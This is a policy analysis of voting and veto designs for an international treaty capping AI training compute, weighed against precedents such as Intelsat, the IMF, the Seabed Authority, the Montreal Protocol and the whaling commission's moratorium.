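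Finke's reasons for a time limit are practical. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, other treaties have used similar clauses, and governments whose view of AI may change quickly will want a way out. But reaching the date doesn't show that AI has become safer. Finke also warns that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could spend the last years preparing to expand, and that anyone hoping to influence the renewal would know when to lobby.

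If chips enforce the rules, they would lock when the rules expire, so expiry would not free a developer state as the lapse of a treaty does. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers extend expiring rules. If the approvers were the United States, China and the bloc, any two could extend the old rule. The United States and China could refuse an extension until the bloc gave in, but their own chips would lock too.

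Aarne and Petrie also warn that a state might publicly sign a stricter rule, then secretly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer rule existed. Requiring a majority of approvers to sign extensions makes this harder, although with three approvers, two could still do it together. Aarne and Petrie suggest devices that would not sign two conflicting versions, but leave the details to later research.

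The World Trade Organization protects rulings in trade disputes against a veto by making adoption the default. A ruling takes effect unless members reach a consensus against it, which would have to include the winning side. An AI regime could similarly put a technical body's proposed cut into effect unless 85 votes rejected it. Any four non-developer states could then protect the cut, but the developer states would lose their veto over tighter limits, and that veto may have been their reason for joining. They might also obstruct decisions in other ways. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

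### Making limits easier to tighten than to relax

A regime could set different rules for tightening and relaxing a limit. Tightening could require the votes of both developer states and at least three of the ten others, and relaxing could require both developer states and at least seven others. Four of those ten could then block a relaxation, but it would take eight to block a tightening. Of the 4,096 voting patterns counted earlier, 968 would allow a tighter limit and 176 a looser one.

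The developer states would keep their vetoes over both raising and lowering the limit, so this rule should be about as acceptable to them as the 85-vote rule. But those vetoes would also let either state block every cut while better algorithms loosened the limit in effect.

Members could deal with this by agreeing on a schedule at the start. If the ceiling were cut by a factor of three every year, to match the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. Stopping the cuts would count as a relaxation and need the votes of seven of the ten other states. A developer state would have to accept the schedule before joining, but could not block individual steps afterwards. But if the trend slowed, the schedule would forbid models that had been lawful the year before, and four states could block a relaxation.

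States would also dispute what counts as a relaxation. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including training runs above the ceiling. A broad enough medical exception would let companies train a very capable general model. Changing how inspectors count operations could also effectively raise the ceiling without altering the number. The stricter voting rule would also have to cover exceptions and counting methods, or the developer states could easily avoid it.

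Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system, limited how long a minority could block some decisions. According to Forethought, its interim rules of 1964 required important decisions to have the support of the United States and of other members with another 12.5 percent of the votes, which meant some European backing. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the additional share fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days, and the Europeans could no longer hold them up. An AI regime could set a similar deadline for decisions to tighten limits, so that a few states could demand time to examine the evidence but not delay the change indefinitely. A deadline would make little sense for decisions to relax limits, because the power to block those is meant to last.

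Aarne and Petrie discuss the opposite one-way rule, under which limits can only become more permissive. The rule is attractive because nobody needs to fear an abusive restriction later. They think it could make sense if a major incident convinced governments that the danger was real but left them unsure how large it was. Members would begin by banning most large computations and then add exceptions for those they knew to be safe. But members could not add restrictions in response to a newly discovered risk, and better algorithms might eventually make computations below the original limit dangerous.

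Any rule that makes a limit hard to relax gives states a chance to hold out for concessions. Finke expects that some actors might work to keep an agreement in place even after safe development had become possible. Four states could, for instance, demand aid or access to models in return for their votes. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people would welcome this leverage as a way to share AI's benefits more fairly. A developer state would see it as a reason not to sign, since it might have to make repeated concessions to escape a limit that no longer served any purpose.

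One compromise is to make the original ceiling permanent and let later cuts expire. In the example used for the participation condition, a state would lose 20 from a bad decision and 6 from leaving. Suppose the 20 comes from losing 1 a year for twenty years. If the cut expired after five years, the state would lose only 5, so it would stay even if it were certain to lose the vote. The other members could then pass a cut over its objection. However, if renewal required the state's consent, it could end the cut by waiting for it to expire.

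### Letting a state opt out

Members could also decide by majority and let a state exempt itself, so that one state's opposition would not stop the others from lowering the training ceiling. The whaling convention does this through objections, and WTO amendments that change members' obligations bind only the members that accept them.

An opt-out satisfies the participation condition by reducing L, the damage from losing a vote. If the United States could opt out and suffer embarrassment worth 1 instead of a restriction worth 20, it would stay even if it lost every vote. But the limit would then no longer bind the United States, the state it was meant for. It would still bind Kenya, where no company would be close to reaching it.

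China would then have to decide whether to observe a cut that the United States ignored. It would gain less from the regime without assurance that the United States was under the same limit, so it would probably opt out too. Both countries could then remain members in good standing even though the regime restrained neither of them.

A treaty could penalize opting out, for example with extra inspections or the loss of access to shared safety research. The penalty has to be smaller than what the state would lose by leaving. In the same example, a state that would lose 6 by leaving would accept a penalty of 4 but would leave rather than accept one of 8. So the treaty can penalize opting out only to the extent that it has already penalized leaving or made membership valuable.

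An opt-out by one developer state could also automatically release the other. If an American opt-out freed China from the cut, the United States would have to weigh its own freedom against the loss of Chinese restraint, which might deter it from opting out for a small gain. But either country could then cancel the cut for both. This amounts to a developer veto, except that the ten other states would still be bound.

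Opt-outs do less harm if the treaty allows them only for later cuts and not for the original ceiling. The United States could then refuse a cut to 10^23 FLOP but could not train above the original 10^24. Opting out of a training ceiling would put everyone at risk, so opt-outs are also better suited to rules that protect a country's own people even if other countries do not follow them. A state that opted out of tests for models used in its hospitals, for example, would mostly put its own patients at risk.

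## Whether vote compromises have kept leading states in

Governments have tried several of these designs in international organisations. In most of them, the United States had the leading technology or paid the largest share of the costs, and the other members wanted a say in how the organisation used the technology or money. If the United States stayed after giving up some control, a developer state might do the same in a threshold regime. But few of these organisations could restrict what the leading state did at home, and none dealt with AI.

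### Intelsat

By the early 1960s the United States could have built a global satellite network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose a joint one because the Kennedy administration wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space and more influence in developing countries, and feared that AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries. The administration committed to a joint system before consulting any other government. It also decided within a month to leave the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per state.

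The United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and a group of European states founded Intelsat and based each member's votes on its expected use of the satellites. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gives the United States 61 percent of the votes, slightly more than the 60.1 percent that Forethought reports. States that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below about 50.6 percent (0.83 × 61), enough to pass ordinary decisions alone.

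The European founders held 30.5 percent, so together they could block fourteen kinds of important decision, which needed an additional 12.5 percent to pass. After 60 days, some of these decisions needed only an additional 8.5 percent, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply together. The United States had insisted on including those three countries in the talks as a counterweight to Europe. If they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay a satellite launch but not prevent it.

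The United States got speed and control from the Intelsat arrangement. An American company, Comsat, managed the system, and Washington secured the high-orbit satellites it preferred. These also suited poorer countries because the ground stations were cheaper. The other members received a share of the returns and free use of inventions from the jointly financed work. Their companies got a share of the contracts when they bid as well as anyone else. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969. Its members made most decisions unanimously.

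The founders had also promised to negotiate permanent terms, and these ended US dominance. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in 1973, no governor on the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. A substantive decision needed either a two-thirds majority of the weighted votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however few votes they held. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could still block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors on its side to block the second as well.

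The leading state stayed even though, in nine years, it went from a guaranteed majority to having no veto on the board that ran the satellites. Under the 1964 terms, it could have left by giving only three months' notice and paying its share of the bills.

The United States' commitment to Intelsat later weakened. Votes depended on use of the system, and by the mid-1980s Comsat had only 24 percent of them, according to the lawyer James Goodale in *The New Cable-TV Act*. In November 1984, President Reagan (1984) determined that satellite systems separate from Intelsat were "required in the national interest". The 1971 treaty obliged the United States to consult the other members first, but they could only make recommendations. The United States remained a member while opening the market to Intelsat's competitors. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, when it faced heavy competition from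 other satellites and fibre-optic cables.

Forethought argues that the United States willingly traded later influence for early influence. The United States expected its technological lead to shrink anyway, and the decision it cared most about, which type of satellite to build, came first. A developer state that expected its AI lead to grow would have less reason to make this trade. If it made the trade anyway, it would keep control in the early years, when other states may most need protection.

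Losing a vote in Intelsat was also much less serious than losing one on a training ceiling would be. The United States might have had to pay for a satellite it didn't want, but it would still have owned part of it. And Intelsat never had to keep two rivals in the same organization, since the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own, much smaller network in 1971.

### A 52 percent share in an AGI project

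Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a similar bargain for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Governments would own a joint project, pay one or more companies to build AGI, and ban frontier training outside the project. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could buy a stake but not be a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would not accept it as one.

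Votes would follow ownership. The United States would own 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that keep the project's rules, whether or not they join, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent.

The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could block them, which would give the Netherlands or South Korea far more power than its shares alone would. Forethought thinks the United States would not accept less than a majority, but concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's people.

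The two-thirds vote requirement may restrain the United States less than it appears to. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares, but without votes. If they bought all 23 percent, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percent, or 67.5 percent of the votes. It could then reach two-thirds alone, and only the requirement that the founders separately agree would constrain it. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* omits the requirement for the founders' agreement.

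Under the same draft, members would need the project's approval to train models above 10^27 FLOP, and the project could change this threshold. Changing it is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently raise or lower it for everyone by simple majority. The proposal's physical safeguards would protect other founders better. They include switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and all the founders' leaders would have access to them. Forethought adds that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept this shared access.

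A jointly owned project also differs from a regulator, as Forethought notes when it distinguishes its plan from "an IAEA for AI". Its owners share the profits and get access to what it builds, so the leading state has a commercial reason to belong even when it loses a vote. A regulator asks that state to give up profits in return for safety. Intelsat and the 52 percent plan are therefore evidence about how governments might share control of building AI, but weaker evidence about whether a developer state would let others stop it from building.

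Rivals can own a project together, as the United States, China and Russia do as members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. According to Forethought, each has about 9 percent of the votes and Europe has about 45 percent, while the budget and many other matters require unanimity. But no member has to stop its own fusion research.

### The International Monetary Fund

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble. A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the amount it commits to the Fund. Amending the IMF's founding articles or changing quotas requires 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has 16.49 percent, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. The United States is the only member that can block these decisions alone.

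IMF members have preserved the United States' veto over amendments as its economic dominance declined. Amendments originally needed 80 percent of the votes, but a 1978 revision raised the requirement to 85 percent, so the United States kept its veto when its share later fell below 20 percent. Other countries could therefore gain votes without taking away the power the United States cared about most.

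Those other countries gained a lender in a crisis, but some have very little say in running it. Ethiopia and 16 other African countries share one director, who casts 1.40 percent of the votes. The more powerful members have made concessions too slowly to satisfy many borrowers, but the arrangement has kept the largest contributor from leaving for eight decades.

The United States has stayed in the IMF even under the second Trump administration, which withdrew the country from 66 international bodies. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* describes the US veto as one reason the Fund appeals to Washington. It also reports that the Fund scaled back its work on climate and gender under American pressure, after Treasury secretary Scott Bessent complained in April 2025 that it spent too much time on them. A year later he said the two sides were "very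 aligned". It is therefore hard to tell how much the veto, rather than these policy changes, kept the United States in the Fund.

The veto has also delayed reforms that American governments supported. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to move about six percentage points of quota to emerging economies, which would make China the third-largest member. The reform needed American approval, and Congress took about five years to give it, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. Until then, the Fund's largest emerging members had fewer votes than the governors and the US administration had agreed they should have.

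A second delay is under way. In December 2023, IMF governors with nearly 93 percent of the votes approved a 50 percent increase in all quotas, due to take effect by November 2024, according to The Business Standard's *IMF governors approve 50% increase in lending resources with no shareholding changes*. The increase needs the consent of members with 85 percent of quotas, so the United States, which holds 17.42 percent, can block it. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) records that in November 2025 the board granted members "another six-month extension" to consent, and the deadline was later moved to November 2026. In October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still seeking congressional approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

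This increase would not reduce American influence. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* notes that the increase leaves every member's share of the votes unchanged and preserves the American veto. So a veto can stall a decision its holder supports, just because a legislature has not acted.

A similar delay would do more damage to an AI regime. Scher and colleagues cite algorithmic progress of a factor of three each year. At that rate, a ceiling left unchanged for five years while Congress delayed would become about 243 times looser in effect. The IMF also rarely asks the United States to do anything it dislikes. It can attach conditions to loans, but the United States does not borrow from it, so American membership shows little about whether a developer state would obey a limit on its own companies.

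### The UN budget dispute of 1985–86

In 1985 the United States paid 25 percent of the UN's regular budget and had one of 159 votes on how to spend it. The General Assembly adopts budgets by a two-thirds majority, so states that paid very little could together approve spending that the largest contributors opposed.

In August 1985, Congress passed an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum to cut the American share of the UN budget to 20 percent unless the UN gave members votes on the budget in proportion to what they paid. The United States then withheld part of its dues. Weighted votes would have required an amendment to the UN Charter, which gives each member of the General Assembly one vote, and most members did not want to give that up.

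UN member states gave the United States much of what it wanted while keeping an equal vote for every state. In December 1986 the General Assembly adopted resolution 41/213, which asked a smaller committee to agree by consensus on an outline of each budget, including its total, before the Assembly considered the details. The United States sat on this committee and could withhold its agreement. The resolution also urged the Assembly to seek the broadest possible agreement.

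Congress revised its demand for weighted votes in 1987, and the Reagan administration released some of the withheld money the following year. Under the compromise, the Assembly generally adopted budgets by consensus until December 2007, when the United States called for a vote and lost by 142 to 1. It did not leave the UN over that defeat. But even with the consensus procedure in place, it had not paid in full, and its debts to the UN exceeded $1 billion in the 1990s.

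This kind of informal bargain would be harder to sustain in an AI regime. In 1985 the United States could press its case by withholding money, and the UN could still function on a smaller budget. A developer state would do so by exceeding the ceiling, and the other members would have no equivalent of a smaller budget to fall back on until it returned.

An informal rule also protects a developer state only while the other states choose to follow it. In 1986 the Assembly kept its full legal power to outvote the United States. The United States could tolerate that because an unwelcome budget would cost it money, which it had already shown it could refuse to pay.

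### The International Seabed Authority

The seabed regime came closer to restricting American companies. In April 1982, 130 states voted for the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, while the United States and three others voted against. President Reagan accepted most of the convention but rejected its rules for deep seabed mining. He objected that the rules would make mining companies transfer technology, limit their production, and give the United States too little influence over decisions. He also objected to a provision that let a future conference change the mining rules for every member, including those that had not ratified the change, once three-quarters of members had ratified it.

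A 1994 agreement dealt with nearly all of these complaints. It removed the production limits, the duty to transfer technology, and the special procedure for changing the rules. It also divided the Authority's 36-member Council into chambers, so that mining investors or major consumers of minerals could block a decision that most developing states supported.

The 1982 text had already reserved a seat for the largest consumer of the minerals, but the United States might one day have lost that position. The 1994 agreement reserved one for the state with the largest economy on the day the convention took effect. That could only be the United States, which would keep the seat even if another economy overtook it. Blocking a decision in a four-member chamber takes three votes, so the seat did not carry a general veto. But the Council needed consensus for some matters, including amendments to the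 mining rules, and a finance committee with guaranteed seats for the five largest contributors also worked by consensus.

Developing states kept their own chamber and a regime that treats the deep seabed as the common heritage of humankind. They also gained paying members when Germany and Britain, which had refused to sign in 1982, joined in the following years.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate together with the convention. The Senate has never voted on either. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block a treaty. Forethought says in its survey that the United States wanted weighted voting and refused to join without it, but omits the American signature. The compromise satisfied the president but not a blocking minority of the Senate, some of whom objected to paying royalties to an international body and to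 losing sovereignty under any voting rule.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 US law, including in areas outside any country's jurisdiction. The US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit within days. The International Seabed Authority's secretary-general and many of its members objected that no state may license such mining alone. The United States replied that it had never accepted the mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

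The most worrying part for AI is how much the other states conceded. They offered a reserved seat, protection against hostile majorities and substantial changes to the rules themselves, and the leading state still stayed out. It lost little, because it already treated the convention's navigation rules as customary law and could benefit from them without joining. A developer state might likewise benefit from other countries' restraint while its own companies kept training frontier models.

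### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the closest precedent for a shared AI threshold. It caps how much of each ozone-destroying chemical a country may produce and consume. Its members can tighten those caps by vote, and the new caps bind every member, including any that voted no.

The original rule favoured the largest users. Without consensus, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of all members' consumption of the chemicals. The United States and Western Europe together could therefore block any adjustment. China and India had not joined, and their consumption was likely to grow.

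In London in 1990, the members replaced the consumption test with a double majority. An adjustment still needs two-thirds of all members voting, but now also needs a majority of the developing countries that qualify for later deadlines and a majority of the other, mostly industrialised, members. It takes effect six months after members receive official notice, and no legislature has to ratify it. The London meeting also created a fund, governed by equal numbers from each group, to help developing countries pay for compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

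The United States has no veto over adjustments to the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. It is one of about 50 members in the industrialised group, and it would need about half of that group, or a third of all members, to block an adjustment. It accepted this rule and has remained a member while the limits became far stricter. In 1990 the members replaced a planned 50 percent cut in the main chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. By sharing control over the limits with other states, the United States got emissions cuts that it could not have achieved alone.

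This was easier partly because the US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated, before the treaty took effect, that a limit would benefit the United States far more than it cost. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) reports the agency's figures. Cutting these chemicals would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If other countries joined, the benefits would rise to about $3.6 trillion. A government that believed these estimates had little reason to fear a vote for stricter limits.

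Companies could also develop substitutes, and the largest American producer, DuPont, expected to sell them. Countries outside the protocol faced trade restrictions, which gave them another reason to join. In 1990, Congress directed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out if the protocol's schedule became stricter, so an international decision did not have to wait for a new American law. Members could obtain exemptions for essential uses that had no good substitute.

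Members have adopted every adjustment to the protocol by consensus, so nobody has tested whether the United States would obey a limit after losing a vote on it. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged reluctant countries to compromise, but the protocol's success doesn't show that a majority can safely overrule the leading state.

Members of the protocol can also vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds all of them, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could copy this by letting members adjust a training ceiling by vote and requiring ratification for a new kind of restriction, such as a ban on certain research. A developer state might still ask for a limit on how far one adjustment could go, because members can lower a number all the way to zero, as the London meeting showed.

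The double majority itself would be harder to copy. The United States could trust the industrialised group because it included Canada, Japan and much of Europe, which had similar economies and mostly similar interests. A group of developer states would contain the United States and its main rival. AI companies also have no substitute for frontier models that would let them stop training at little cost, and the two governments do not agree that a ceiling's benefits would be many times its cost. A country that kept training frontier models might also gain a decisive military advantage, a much larger benefit than the cheap refrigerators a country could get by continuing to make ozone-depleting chemicals.

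### The IAEA Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, gives advanced states seats on its Board of Governors but no veto. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member state from each region those ten leave out. These states normally fill 13 of the board's 35 seats, and the agency's General Conference elects states to the other 22.

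Each member of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds. If all 35 members vote, 12 can block the budget, so the states designated for their advanced nuclear technology could block it together but not alone. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3. Russia and China voted against the finding, but both remained members.

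The United States has been a member since the agency began in 1957, although it suspended its participation for some months in 1982–83. Membership gave it a secure seat and inspectors who watch for other states developing nuclear weapons. Other members gained elected seats, technical help with civilian nuclear power, and some assurance that their neighbours were not building nuclear weapons.

Designating states each year would let an AI regime keep up with changes in who leads. A newcomer such as France could take a reserved seat without an amendment. Because the seat would carry no veto, governments would have less reason to build a frontier model merely to gain power in the regime.

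The leading nuclear states accept majority decisions by the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) partly because those decisions rarely restrict them. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and the agency does not limit their warheads. To force a state to comply, the Board must turn to the Security Council, where the same five have vetoes. An AI regime built on this model might get the United States and China to help inspect other states, but to restrain those two it would need powers over its leading members that the IAEA has never had.

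### Why some compromises worked

The cases differ both in how much control the United States kept and in how much the organisation's decisions could restrict it at home.

| Regime | Could the United States block alone? | Could decisions restrict it at home? | Did it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | No, it needed three allies | Very little | Yes, but it allowed competitors |
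| IMF | Yes, on the largest decisions | Very little | Yes |
| UN budget, after 1986 | In practice, through consensus | No, they affected its dues | Yes, with large debts |
| Seabed Authority | On some matters, had it joined | Yes, its mining companies | It never ratified |
| Montreal Protocol | No | Yes, its chemical companies | Yes |
| IAEA Board | No | Very little | Yes, with one brief suspension |

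A veto was neither necessary nor sufficient for the United States to take part in these regimes. It stayed in Intelsat, the IAEA and the Montreal Protocol without one. It stayed out of the seabed regime even though other states had offered it a permanent seat and the power to block some important changes.

Sharing votes was fairly easy where decisions could hardly restrict the United States, because the damage from losing a vote (L) was small. In an AI regime, votes would be easiest to share on similar matters, such as its budget.

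Only the seabed regime and the Montreal Protocol could seriously restrict American companies, and voting rules do not explain why the first failed and the second succeeded. The United States would have had more formal protection in the Seabed Council than it has under the Montreal Protocol. The difference was mostly in the benefit of belonging, b. The United States' own experts had concluded that ozone limits would benefit Americans enormously, while the seabed rules offered the country little it could not get without joining.

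Six organisations are too few for a statistical comparison, and the United States was the leading state in nearly all of them, so they provide almost no evidence of what China would accept. The sample also leaves out organisations that governments tried and failed to create, which makes compromise look easier than it is. In the late 1940s, for example, governments drafted a charter for an International Trade Organization with equal votes, but the Truman administration gave up on getting it through Congress. Forethought blames the equal votes, although American businesses also disliked much of the charter.

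Its replacement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, also gave each member one vote. Forethought suggests that the Western powers accepted this because members mostly used the agreement to negotiate with one another and could easily withdraw. A threshold regime that punished withdrawal heavily would lack that reassurance, so the developer states would probably demand more votes.

If the US government believed that unrestricted training endangered Americans as clearly as ozone loss did, it might accept a ceiling that other states could tighten without its consent. It would still want to know that China was bound by the same ceiling, a problem with no close equivalent in the ozone negotiations. If it saw no such danger, the seabed case suggests that a reserved seat and a share of the blocking power would not persuade it to join.

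## Whether leading states leave because they are outvoted

People who want a veto for developer states assume that leading states leave mainly because other members outvote them. If so, we would expect states to withdraw after losing votes that matter to them, and mostly from organisations whose decisions are binding. They would rarely withdraw from organisations where they hold a veto or can ignore the result.

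Governments may also leave for domestic reasons. A new president may dislike an organisation's aims, want to save money, or have promised voters to defend national sovereignty. If so, departures should follow elections at home more closely than lost votes in the organisation, and a government should be as ready to leave an advisory body as one whose votes are binding. This matters for AI because giving a developer state extra votes would help keep it in the regime only if being outvoted would make it leave.

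### The whaling moratorium

The clearest case of a state leaving because it kept losing votes comes from the International Whaling Commission. The Commission administers the rules of a 1946 convention, which were meant to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. Each member has one vote, and changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. Many countries with no whaling industry joined in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In July 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season.

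A member could escape the new zero limit by lodging an objection in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018). Norway kept its objection and still hunts whales commercially as a member. Japan withdrew its objection later in the 1980s, after the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters, so the limit applied to Japan. It continued to catch whales under an exception for scientific research, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme killed more whales than its aims justified. Japan then started a new research programme.

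In September 2018, at a meeting in Brazil, Japan made a last attempt to change the rules. It proposed catch limits for whale stocks that the commission's scientists considered healthy, and a new committee to recommend those limits. It also wanted to amend the convention so that a simple majority could change a catch limit. The day before the vote, members had reaffirmed the moratorium by 40 to 27, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). Japan's proposal lost by 41 votes to 27, with 2 abstentions, so it would have failed even under the simple majority Japan wanted.

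Japan's vice-minister for fisheries, Masaaki Taniai, told the meeting that his government would reassess its position in the commission and consider every option. Japan announced its withdrawal that December, left on 30 June 2019, and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

The three-quarters rule had allowed Japan and its allies to block new restrictions. At the same meeting, a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed with 39 votes for and 25 against, because it needed 48 to pass. But Japan also needed three-quarters of the votes to bring back commercial whaling. A developer state could end up in the same position if it had enough votes to stop others from lowering a training ceiling but too few to raise one it had come to regret.

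The experience of other whaling states suggests that an opt-out might have kept Japan in. Norway and the Soviet Union lost the same vote in 1982 but kept their objections, and being able to ignore the ban may have helped persuade them to stay. Russia has remained a member since. Iceland, which had not objected, left in 1992 and came back in 2002 with a retroactive objection that some members disputed. Neither Iceland nor Japan had an opt-out in force when it left, but other members without one stayed. Brazil and South Korea voted against the moratorium and lodged no objection, and Peru withdrew the objection it had made. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) also links Canada's departure in 1982 to the moratorium.

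Lost votes only partly explain Japan's decision. It had stayed for almost 37 years after the moratorium vote, and domestic politics may have affected the timing. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's district included a whaling port, and his party's secretary-general represented another whaling town. Japan also gained very little from membership, because other countries' restraint did not protect it from any danger. A developer state that feared its rival's models would have more to lose by leaving.

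### The ILO and UNESCO

The United States has also left organisations after losing votes, but most of those votes could not bind it. The International Labour Organization (ILO) drafts labour treaties, which apply only to countries that ratify them. Employers' and workers' delegates vote alongside government delegates at its conference. In June 1975 the conference voted to admit the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer, and the American labour delegates walked out.

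That November, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. He complained that delegates from communist countries did not represent independent workers or employers, that the ILO condemned human rights abuses selectively, and that it was becoming politicised. The United States left in November 1977. It returned in February 1980, after President Carter concluded that the other members had done enough to address these complaints.

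The ILO case partly supports both explanations. The United States left partly because it could not stop majorities from passing resolutions it found offensive, but those resolutions did not restrict what it did at home. A government may therefore leave over symbolic defeats, so an AI body that issued only declarations could still lose a member by outvoting it.

The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, twice, and will leave again on 31 December 2026 unless it reverses its decision. The Reagan administration gave notice in December 1983, citing politicisation and poor management, and withdrew a year later. The United States returned in 2003 under George W. Bush. UNESCO had by then cut its budget and overhauled its hiring, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that the United States wanted international support for the Iraq war.

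In October 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. American laws from the 1990s prohibited funding for a UN agency that did this, so the United States stopped paying its dues. The first Trump administration withdrew the country from UNESCO in 2018, citing bias against Israel among its reasons. Biden rejoined in 2023, partly because he did not want China to gain influence over global standards while the United States was absent. Trump gave notice of another withdrawal in July 2025.

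The 2011 vote clearly damaged relations, but the Obama administration, which lost it, kept the United States in UNESCO. Reagan and Trump decided to leave, and Bush and Biden decided to return. Each member had one vote throughout, so the voting rule alone cannot explain why the United States left under some presidents and returned under others.

### The World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement

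The World Health Organization (WHO) has more formal power than UNESCO. Each member has one vote in its assembly, which can adopt health regulations that bind every member except those that reject them by a deadline. Trump gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave, and Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office. Trump restarted it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

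In his order withdrawing the United States from the WHO, Trump blamed the organization for mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic, failing to reform and yielding to political pressure from its members. He also complained that the United States paid far more than China. He did not mention any vote that the United States had lost.

In July 2025, while the withdrawal was under way, the administration also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks. It argued that the amendments would give the WHO too much influence over American health policy and would bind the United States even after it left. The United States had not been outvoted on the amendments, since the members adopted them by consensus in 2024 after negotiations in which the Biden administration took part.

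The United States could refuse any new WHO health regulation it disliked, and its use of that right shows that binding rules can provoke a government even if nobody has outvoted it. It left the WHO anyway, so an opt-out does not always keep a state in an organization, although one may have helped to keep Norway in the whaling commission.

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country writes its own target and no majority can change it. The United States left in November 2020 under Trump and rejoined under Biden 107 days later. Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and the country is due to leave the wider UN climate convention in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). The convention does not require the United States to cut pollution (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global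 climate treaty*, 2026), and its parties make decisions by consensus.

Trump objects to the purpose of these agreements. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that he has called global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". He opposes even a target that the country sets for itself, so no change to the voting rules would have kept the United States in. The article also describes people at the November 2026 climate summit who were already looking to the 2028 presidential election for an American return.

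### Sixty-six bodies

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 international bodies. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists 31 UN bodies and 35 others. *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (White House) says that many of these bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" and that they waste taxpayers' money.

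Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed similar faults, including that the institutions had been "captured by the interests of actors advancing their own agendas", according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Full List*. The claim of capture was the closest the administration came to complaining that other members had outvoted it.

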